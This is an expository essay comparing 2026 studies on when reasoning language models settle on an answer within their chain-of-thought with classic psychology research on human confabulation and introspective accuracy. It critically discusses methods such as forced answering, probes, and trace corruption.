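Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, write this record for a trace of $n$ sentences as $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning. The last switch is at

$$t^* = \max\{\, i \in \{0,\dots,n-1\} : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\},$$

with $t^* = -1$ if the answer never changes. The commitment point is one sentence later, at $t^*+1$. Suppose the forced answers to a multiple-choice question run C, B, C, D, D, D, D. The answer changes after $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$, so $t^* = 2$ and the commitment point is the third sentence.

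An answer can be settled well before its commitment point, as in the earlier multiplication example. It can also remain unsettled after that point, because the commitment point describes a single trace, and other continuations from the same prefix might have ended in a different answer.

Looking back from the end can also make an outcome seem decided sooner than it was. Suppose two players bet on many tosses of a fair coin, and whoever wins more tosses wins the game. In about half of all long games, the lead changes for the last time before half-time. Yet someone who bets on the leader at half-time will win only three times in four. So even if the typical commitment point is halfway through a trace, the outcome may still have been open then.

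### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. They conclude that much of the reasoning is redundant.

Both figures combine four different tasks. The researchers smoothed the records so that a new answer counted only if it lasted several sentences. After this smoothing, the answer changed in about 1 per cent of cases where the model had to pick a tool from a list, 33 per cent of multiple-choice questions, 37 per cent of search queries and 77 per cent of mathematics problems with a numerical answer. An average across these tasks depends heavily on how many examples of each it includes.

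The 760-token figure also seems to exclude every query in which the answer never changed. Almost all the tool-selection traces were of that kind, and including them would put nearly all of the tool-selection text after the commitment point, but the reported share is 57 per cent. The tool-selection average of 856 tokens appears to come from only about a dozen traces out of a thousand.

Smoothing, which ignores brief changes of answer, makes commitment look earlier. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer briefly changed and then reverted about twice per trace. Ignoring these flips raised the average amount of text after the last switch from 555 to 867 tokens. On problems from AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics contest, it raised the share of the trace after the last switch from 16 to 33 per cent. Datta and colleagues regard the flips as local instability, and some may come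 from cutting the trace at an awkward place. But a model with two answers nearly tied would also flip between them, and smoothing would then discard evidence that the outcome was still open.

Their test of early stopping avoids the problem of hindsight. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's activity so far, whether the current forced answer would match the final one, and stopped the trace when the probe was confident enough. This saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Full traces averaged about 1,280 tokens on multiple-choice questions and 2,030 on mathematics, so a sizeable part of the text was unnecessary for the answer. The rest did matter, because stopping almost immediately lowered accuracy by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 points on mathematics.

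### What a reader of the text can tell

A forced answer may stop changing long before the trace states it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this delay by comparing three ways to predict the final answer from part of a trace. The first was a probe that combined the model's activity across all the tokens so far, since probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The second was forced answering, and the third used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the text so far and name the answer indicated there, or reply that there was none yet.

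They tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates.

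Boppana and colleagues quantified this contrast by measuring how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace and subtracting the reader's rate from the probe's. The gap for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. They call reasoning with a large gap "performative" because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it already has.

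The measure compares rates of improvement, so it can miss a constant lead. If the probe was always 20 points ahead of the reader, the gap would be zero. If the probe rose from 90 to 95 per cent while the reader rose from 15 to 95, it would be 0.75. The gap of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that the text contained everything the probe could detect, and on GPQA-Diamond the probe and the forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the reader.

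A large gap is not evidence of pretence either. The reader had instructions to wait until the trace indicated an answer, so a large gap would also appear if the model explained first and gave its conclusion afterwards. Someone who knows the capital of Peru might still talk about the country's history before naming Lima.

Whether a question needs reasoning also depends on the model, since a small model may have to work through a question that a large one answers from memory. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux comparison on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. For the full model, with 671 billion, the probe was accurate almost at once.

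The same team looked at passages where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden insight. These passages appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so the language is more than a habit of style. But the team found inconsistent evidence that the passages and the shifts occurred at the same moment. A hard question could produce both without either causing the other.

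### Choosing a move in a grid

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS 20B a small maze drawn in text, in which it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model received the current maze, wrote a reasoning trace and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 1,276 of these decisions. They forced an answer at up to 80 points in each trace, usually 20 tokens apart, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves at every point.

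The probability of the move the model eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move switched six times on average, and the chance that it would differ at the next test fell from 13 per cent in the first tenth to 2 per cent in the last tenth. The median commitment point was 0.49 of the way through, so about half of a typical trace came after the preferred move had stopped changing.

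Okcu and colleagues could also identify a sentence that stated the conclusion in 753 decisions. The preferred move had stopped changing before that sentence in all but one of these cases, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This looks like the interval between the readiness potential and W time, but it is far more consistent from case to case.

However, the way the researchers identified the conclusion makes a long lead likely. The sentence had to present the final move as a conclusion or answer, and no different move could be mentioned after it. A trace can discuss a move at length before any sentence meets that condition. The first mention of any move as a candidate came much earlier, at a median of 0.30 of the trace. Only 37 per cent of decisions reached their commitment point before that mention, so in most cases the text had already named a possible move while the preference was still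 changing. But even in the text before any such mention, the probability of the final move rose from 0.35 to 0.92, so the model was not simply repeating a move it had written down.

Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference switched at least once more in 8.9 per cent of cases. The overall risk of a switch when any move has a probability above 0.9 must be higher, because this figure leaves out the moments when the model gave that probability to a move it later abandoned, and a switch always followed those moments.

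The researchers also had GPT-OSS 20B sort the sentences of its traces by function. Before the commitment point, 68 per cent of sentences described the maze and 25 per cent were problem-solving. Afterwards, the problem-solving share rose to 45 per cent. The model could have been building a case for a move it had already chosen or checking a provisional choice that happened to hold up, and the labels don't distinguish between the two.

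If the model switched moves because it noticed mistakes about the maze, its answers to questions about the maze should become correct at the same time. For 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked the model six questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Of 682 switches in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. The model may instead have been revising its route, which the six questions did not cover.

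### Damaging the text on either side of the boundary

If the text after the commitment point has no effect on the answer, damaging it should make no difference. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested this, but located the point differently. They measured the model's confidence $p_i$ in its forced answer after each sentence and looked for the largest single rise:

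$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so it tended to jump at one sentence. The researchers call that sentence the commitment boundary. The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in Google's Gemma 4 26B, depending on the task, and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS 20B.

These figures cover only questions on which reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces where the model was right without any reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The exclusions make the finding more interesting, because even when the model needed to reason, it kept writing well after its confidence had jumped. But we can't use these figures to estimate how often a trace is unnecessary from the start.

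For the damage test, the researchers used GPT-OSS 20B's traces on problems from AIME 2025. They changed a given share of the numbers in the text by between 1 and 5 and then forced an answer. This is how many of the original answers survived:

| Numbers changed | Damage before the boundary | Damage after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much more it matters than the later text. When the researchers damaged the later text, the model could still use the correct working in the earlier text. But when they damaged the earlier text, they also removed everything after the boundary, which would often have repeated the result. A fairer comparison would keep the later text in both conditions.

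Scalena and colleagues describe reasoning after the boundary as "epiphenomenal", which in philosophy means produced by a process but having no effects of its own. The word doesn't fit in that sense, because damaging half the numbers after the boundary changed 28 per cent of the answers. A defender could reply that the damage introduces false information, including wrong copies of the answer, and so shows how bad text can affect an answer. The original text added nothing, because the model gave the same answer when the researchers cut the trace at the boundary.

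That reply is a good reason to call the later text redundant, but the model still uses the text, even if the correct version leaves the answer unchanged. Similarly, a second traffic light that always matches the first makes no difference to the traffic, but it would cause accidents if it showed the wrong colour. Scalena and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the later text is useless, since it may help in later turns of a conversation or affect confidence in ways that a forced answer doesn't reveal.

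*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Dalton studied how versions of Olmo 3 7B add long numbers, and hid selected parts of the model's working by blocking its attention to them. In the fully trained version, hiding the line that applied a carried digit changed the relevant digit of the answer about as often as hiding a random line. Hiding both that line and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, caused more errors than hiding a random pair. The model seems able to do without either line when it can still attend to the other. But hiding both also disturbed other digits, so the carry may not explain the whole effect.

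Dalton argues that such backups complicate claims that reasoning is performative because local changes don't alter the answer. This is a strong objection to tests that remove one sentence at a time, but a weaker one to cutting the trace at the boundary, which removes all the later sentences together, including any that could replace one another.

### Moving and adding text

Okcu's team also paired the maze from one decision with the beginning of a trace from another, in which the model had made a different move. They did this 396 times, with cuts at about 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the borrowed trace. When forced to answer, the model gave the move from the borrowed trace an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, and the move it had originally made in that maze only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning made little difference.

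This is good evidence that the written text affects the action, but it is less clear that the *reasons* in it do. Most of the text before the commitment point describes the maze, so the borrowed trace often gave the model a false account of where it was. The model may have acted on that account instead of the correct maze in the prompt. It is also odd that a tenth of a borrowed trace gave that trace's move a probability of about 0.6, when the eventual move averaged only 0.35 over the first tenth of the model's own traces. The choice of which decisions to pair may have contributed to this difference.

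In a second test, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that, on a second look, the model's second choice was the correct move. They report results for 201 cases in which the model eventually made a different move. When that eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the forced answer always changed to the suggested move. When the probability was 0.95 or above, the forced answer still changed to the suggested move 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

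The model had to answer right after reading the suggested move, with no chance to check it and return to its first choice, so it might have just copied the suggestion. The result shows that the forced answer was easy to change after the commitment point, but not that the model would have acted on the suggestion if it had continued reasoning.

Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity of the last twelve tokens towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as a random push of equal strength. Replacing all the activity at those tokens in one layer with activity from another trace worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Cox and colleagues had also found that steering barely affected this model. Okcu and colleagues point out that no steering direction is known to work on this model, so their failure may be due to the method.

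### A decision that forms late

*Why2Speak* reports a task in which the model's decision seems to form during the reasoning. Qwen3-8B read a conversation between several people and had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at that point. Before any reasoning, a probe on the model's activity predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A predictor using only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the model's activity added almost nothing. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, and most of the increase came near the end.

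A probe that reads activity at the end of a trace may only be detecting a conclusion that the model has already written down, so the high final figure is weak evidence about when the decision formed. The low figure before reasoning doesn't have this problem, and it probably isn't low because the probe missed a decision that was already there. When the researchers trained a version of the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted its decisions with an AUC of 0.997. So an early decision is possible on this task, and whether one forms depends on how the model has learned to do it.

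The experiment also exposes a weakness of forced answering, because a forced answer in this task partly reflects the interruption itself. With reasoning switched off, the original model decided to speak at almost every opportunity, including 99 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, that figure was 23 per cent. Cutting a trace short pushed the model back towards speaking, and replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions. The content of the reasoning had a modest effect too, since the first half of the real trace brought decisions closer to those after a full trace than the filler did.

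Dalton's addition experiment supports the view that a model can need its written steps to reach the right answer, though it didn't measure when answers stopped changing. On problems that it finished both ways, the fully trained version of Olmo 3 was 6.2 percentage points more accurate with written reasoning than without it. Its traces also helped earlier versions of the model more than their own traces did. However, its gain from reasoning was not significantly larger than the earliest version's, so the experiment doesn't show that the later training caused it.

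### Why the estimates differ

The results are more consistent than titles such as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* suggest. The table gives positions as fractions of the trace, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

| Source | Model and task | What marks the point | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, mathematics, logic and science | Largest rise in confidence | 0.13 to 0.23 |
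| Scalena and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, same tasks | Largest rise in confidence | 0.43 to 0.68 |
| Okcu and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, moves in a maze | Last switch | 0.49 |
| Okcu and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, moves in a maze | Final move stays above 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Last switch, before smoothing | About 0.57 |
| *Why2Speak* | Qwen3-8B, speaking or staying silent | Probe clearly beats the text | Near the end |

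Changing only the definition can move the point a long way. In the maze, the preferred move typically stopped changing at 0.49, but its probability didn't stay above 0.8 until 0.65. Forced answers suggest that the model was only leaning towards the move between those points. The last switch suits someone who wants to argue that a decision came early, because a move with a probability of 0.4 can already be ahead of the other three.

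Differences between models are harder to interpret, because the commitment point's position is a fraction of the whole trace and so depends on how much the model writes afterwards. If a model commits at token 400 and stops at token 800, the position is 0.5. If it keeps checking until token 2,000, the position is 0.2, even though it committed at the same token. When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from medium to high on mathematics problems, the text after the last switch grew from 307 to 824 tokens, and from 25 to 40 per cent of the trace. The early boundary in Gemma 4 may reflect long checking as well as quick commitment.

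Task difficulty has a clearer effect on whether an answer changes than on where the last change comes. Before smoothing, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on 81 per cent of mathematics problems and 41 per cent of multiple-choice questions. But among traces with a change, the last one came slightly earlier on the mathematics problems. In the maze, the commitment point came at 0.32 in the shortest quarter of traces and 0.60 in the longest quarter, but longer traces need not mean harder decisions. An initial bias also mattered. The model favoured moving right before it had done any reasoning, and decisions to move right had the earliest commitment points.

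Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty made a large difference, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more. The teams' choice of questions may explain much of this disagreement. MMLU-Redux contains many questions that a large model can answer without reasoning, and Scalena's team excluded such questions. The remaining questions all required some reasoning, so there was less variation in difficulty to affect the result.

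## What people say caused their behaviour

When a model keeps writing after its commitment point, it writes reasons for an answer it would already give. People do something similar when they tell a friend why they took a job or bought a coat, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often the reasons people give are the real ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) likens unfaithful reasoning traces to a gap, documented in human psychology, between what people report and the process that governs their behaviour. Some experiments find such a gap, but in others people describe very accurately how they made their choices.

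### Contents and processes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, such as judging, choosing and solving problems. They accepted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan, and that they remember their own past. Nisbett and Wilson called this knowledge of content. But in their view, people can't observe the process by which a stimulus produces a response.

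People asked for their mother's maiden name usually recall it at once but can't say how. One of Nisbett and Wilson's acquaintances thought he could explain it, because he had first remembered his uncle's surname, which was the same. But the uncle's name was an intermediate result, and he still couldn't say how he had retrieved it.

People are rarely stumped like this when asked about their choices. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they answer by judging which causes are plausible. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just be applying a general theory that this is why people enjoy parties, perhaps after checking that none of his enemies had come. His report will be right if the plausible cause was also the real one, but not if he failed to notice the real cause or would never have suspected it.

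In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and many seemed worried about the interviewer's sanity.

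In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning the relevant pair doubled the chance of a target answer, here Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Those answers may often have been true, because about half of the students who gave a target word would have given it without learning the pair. Nisbett and Wilson admit that participants may often have been right to think something else mattered more.

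People also reported influences that had no effect. In one experiment, 152 students read a disturbing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

An experiment by Norman Maier (1931) comes closer to reasoning. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution, which most people did not think of, was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most said it had just dawned on them. One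 participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them mentioned the moving cord. But Maier had given some people a useless hint beforehand, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped. So those who correctly named the moving cord may only have picked a plausible cause.

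Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. However, the researchers' own predictions about which stimuli would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Observers who were not there

If people explain themselves with shared theories, someone who never took part should give the same explanations. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it mentioned an excellent academic record, a spilled cup of coffee or a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers,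 who did not see the file, answered general questions, such as how someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for that person.

These are the correlations for the average reports:

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

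Participants accurately reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but observers were accurate too, and their guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. It is common knowledge that a good academic record should affect a judgement of intelligence. On the other three ratings, both groups made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

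That is a good test, but each correlation in this experiment compares only five averages, one per factor. If we treat them as a sample of five, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.79. Averaging also hides individual differences. An attractive applicant might charm one reader and put off another, and both readers might report this accurately, but the two effects could cancel out in the average. Smith and Miller (1978) criticised the statistics and reanalysed the experiment in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

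They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that the theory is hard to refute if every accurate report counts as a lucky guess. The second objection is slightly overstated, because a participant who consistently did better than well-informed observers would count against the theory. But agreement between participants and observers doesn't prove that both were guessing, just as a witness who saw a theft and a detective who worked out what happened may name the same thief.

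Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the comparison with observers is confounded and that the original studies do not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, which are cues to what an experimenter expects. Someone asked whether a passage affected them may assume that it was supposed to, and so may an observer. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged this possibility for the factors that had no effect, and had also conceded that people might deny the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

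The stocking study also raises the separate question of what counts as the cause of a choice. Suppose a shopper handles the pairs from left to right, and the last one seems slightly softer because she handled it most recently. She chooses it and says it felt softer. Her report doesn't explain why it felt softer, but it may correctly describe what led to the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that they mistake reasoning and remembering for introspection.

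A defender of Nisbett and Wilson can reply that when we ask why someone chose something, we want to know how the stimulus influenced the response. If an employer rejects an applicant because of her accent but sincerely believes that she seemed less competent, the employer's explanation leaves out the influence of the accent, which is what we most need to know. Similarly, the shopper's report can accurately describe her experience and still be a poor guide to what would have changed her choice.

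### An explanation from half a brain

A split-brain patient is a much clearer case of confabulation, because the experimenters controlled what the speaking half of the brain could see. Surgeons sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the brain's two hemispheres. After this operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, while one flashed to the right reaches only the left, which usually controls speech.

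Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a teenage patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, controlled mainly by the left hemisphere, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked why, P.S. stated as fact that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere had seen his left hand choose the shovel but had not seen the snow that prompted the choice.

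The case shows that a person can explain an act fluently and confidently without any information about what prompted it. But the surgery had cut a connection that other people still have, so we can't infer from this case how often they explain themselves this way. The case also differs from the stocking study, where shoppers could see the position of each pair but failed to recognise its influence. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain never received the relevant information.

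### Written reasons for a choice of cards

P.S. and the shoppers gave their explanations after acting. In *Dual Processes in Reasoning?* (1975), Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans had people write down reasons as part of a logic problem, which is closer to a reasoning trace.

The problem uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are B, G, 3 and 8, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true? Only a card with a B and a number other than 3 would break it, so the right cards are the B and the 8. Many people choose the B and the 3.

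When the rule is instead "If there is a B on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other", people again tend to choose the B and the 3. This time they are correct, because a card with both would break the rule. One simple explanation for both results is matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards named in the rule, regardless of its meaning.

Wason and Evans gave people both kinds of rule and asked them to write down why they had selected or rejected each card. With the negative rule, people typically gave the logically sound explanation that a B on the back of the 3 would prove the rule false. With the affirmative rule, they tended to write that a B on the back of the 3 would prove the rule *true*. If people had chosen correctly under the negative rule because they understood falsification, they should also have selected the 8 under the affirmative rule. Even those who had just solved the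 negative version generally did not.

Wason and Evans concluded that the choices and the justifications came from different kinds of process. Evans and Stanovich (2013) list the paper among the origins of dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slower, deliberate thinking.

Another possible explanation is that people did think about falsification with the negative rule, which practically names the combination that would break it, and then reasoned badly about the affirmative rule. Both written explanations might then be accurate. Researchers can separate logic from matching by using four versions of the rule, with a "not" in the first half, the second half, both or neither (Lucas, 2007). With "If there is *not* a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other", for example, the right cards are the G and the 8, but matching favours the B and the 3. Across such versions,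 people choose the cards named in the rule more often than logic alone can explain. This is good evidence for matching bias in general, but it doesn't show which individuals' written reasons played no part in their choices.

In a follow-up, *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task* (1976), Evans and Wason told different groups that different sets of cards were the correct solution and asked them to explain why. People readily justified whichever solution they had been given. People can thus easily produce logical-sounding reasons for a choice they did not make, though participants who trusted the researchers had good reason to look for an argument for the stated solution.

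Later experiments looked at what people do before they choose. In *Deciding Before You Think* (1996), Evans asked people to point a mouse at whichever card they were considering, and found that they spent much longer on the cards they later selected. He argued that the rule's wording had already drawn their attention to those cards, and that they used the time to justify selecting them. Eye-tracking by Ball, Lucas and colleagues (2003) also found longer looks at the selected cards, which counts against critics' suspicion that people were merely hovering over a card before clicking on it. Lucas and Ball (2005) then had people think aloud during the task, and again reported signs of rationalisation.

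Longer looks at a card fit Evans's theory that people are searching for a justification, but we would also expect them if careful thought about the card led people to select it. We can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

### When the leading option bends the evidence

Deliberation can also be biased towards one answer and still affect the outcome. In *The Distortion of Information during Decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) gave participants information about two options one fact at a time. After each fact, participants rated how strongly it favoured either option and said which option was now ahead. Other people rated the same facts in a setting where no preference could build up. Predecisional distortion is the difference between the two groups' ratings, measured in the direction of the leading option.

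In an invented example, someone choosing between two flats currently prefers flat A, and then reads a fact about the two kitchens. On a scale from 1 (strongly favours A) to 9 (strongly favours B), neutral readers rate the fact 6, slightly in favour of B. The person who prefers A rates it 5, in favour of neither, which is a distortion of one point towards A.

Russo and colleagues found that people consistently distorted new facts in favour of the option already ahead, and did so more when they were more confident about it. An early preference could therefore affect how people weighed everything that came later. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) used this effect by first presenting the facts that favoured an option people had earlier judged worse. Once that option was ahead, people distorted later facts in its favour and tended to choose it.

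The leading option can still lose. If neutral readers would rate the next fact about the flats an 8, the same distortion only lowers it to a 7, which may be enough to put B ahead. In the terms used for reasoning traces, the person's leaning towards A affects how they deliberate but does not settle the outcome.

This also complicates the question of whether their reasons are true. If the person finally takes flat A and says that the kitchens were about equally good, they are accurately reporting how they judged the kitchens. But they judged them that way partly because they already preferred A, and that judgement then influenced their final choice.

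### Thinking aloud and explaining

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that much of the dispute came from treating all verbal reports alike. On their account, people can say aloud whatever they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". Saying this takes a little time but should not change how they do the calculation.

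Asking them to explain why they split 17 into 10 and 7 is different, because they may never have thought about the reason. They then have to come up with one, which can change how they do the task. If they are asked afterwards, they may also have forgotten much of what they were attending to, and they will tend to fill the gaps by inference. Later tests of such retrospective reports found a lot of forgetting and fabrication.

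On this view, the shoppers in the stocking study were asked for the wrong thing. If they never attended to position as a reason, it was never in their short-term memory for them to report. That would explain their failure without implying that people who think aloud are making things up. But this view also agrees with much of Nisbett and Wilson's argument, since even the best think-aloud report will omit any influence that never reaches attention.

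In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, to test whether speaking during a task changes performance. The studies compared people who spoke with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both made people slower.

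The near-zero effect is evidence that thinking aloud leaves the underlying thinking largely intact. It does not show that the spoken thoughts are complete or that they caused the answer. Humming while doing easy sums could also leave accuracy unchanged without contributing to the answers.

People do better when they have to explain each step, and they seem to notice things they would otherwise miss. This is a reason not to treat every explanation as mere commentary. Reasoning traces also improve answers, but perhaps not in the same way, since the people in these experiments could also have done the task silently.

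### How accurately people report their own weights

Nisbett and Wilson discussed one group of studies in which people's reports were somewhat accurate. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers who judged a series of cases could say, at least roughly, how much weight they had given each piece of information. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since a stockbroker could recite the textbook weights before seeing any stocks. They called for studies that compared people's reports with what others would have guessed.

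Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, made such a comparison with ordinary choices. In each of three studies, about 240 people made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. In two studies they chose between imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the other they chose between real films, and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined the attributes.

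The researchers then worked out from the choices how each person had actually decided. In the standard model, an option's value is

$$V = \sum_j w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is its score on attribute $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight the person gives to that attribute. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.1, has a value of about 0.70. A smaller one with a good kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 0.9, has a value of about 0.56, so the person picks the large home.

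People can also simplify by looking at only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they care about, or noting only which option is better on each attribute and ignoring by how much. Someone who gave size and kitchen equal weight would prefer the smaller home in this example, with a total of 1.4 against 1.0. Because different methods can lead to different choices, the researchers can infer from many choices which method a person was probably using. The standard model was the best fit for only 40 per cent of participants. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, and Morris and colleagues think this probably led them to misjudge how much people knew.

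For each participant, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine weights inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Some of these correlations were high because about half of the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, and most of them could name it. Without the participants who used a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, where fewer people had used just one.

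People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers also recruited observers, each of whom saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. The observers had much more information than the one-line descriptions in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. Even so, their average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Participants also identified their own method more often than the observers did, so by Nisbett and Wilson's own test, the participants knew something that the observers did not.

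Morris and colleagues described the task with the homes to 147 decision scientists, who did not expect this result. They predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. But for the method, they predicted on average that 36 per cent would be fully correct, which was almost exactly right.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have had an advantage over observers without introspecting. Someone may know from past flat-hunting that they hate small rooms, and repeat that. But people with more experience of such choices were not more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. Both findings suggest that the advantage did not come only from background knowledge, though neither rules that out.

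The task probably made introspection easier than it often is. Every attribute appeared by name in a table, and the researchers had told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. Preferences between homes are also less embarrassing to report than, say, prejudices.

Farber (2026) found much less agreement for food choices. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 people named top priorities that matched those implied by their choices. But each person made only 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, whereas Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that a large number was necessary. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from poor estimates of what people's choices implied, rather than from poor self-knowledge. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites Morris and colleagues and examines whether language models can similarly report on their own decisions.

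### What is left of the 1977 thesis

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would be right when the real influences were noticeable and plausible, and the size of a home is both, so accurate reports in this task are not surprising in themselves. But participants were also more accurate than observers who saw the same choices, which is harder for Nisbett and Wilson to explain. They could reply that a weight is an evaluation, and so one of the mental contents they said people know. However, they had also used weights to test whether people know how information affects their judgements, so reclassifying weights now would protect the thesis by making it much less interesting. The reply also works badly for the choice method, because "I looked at only one attribute" describes a procedure rather than an evaluation.

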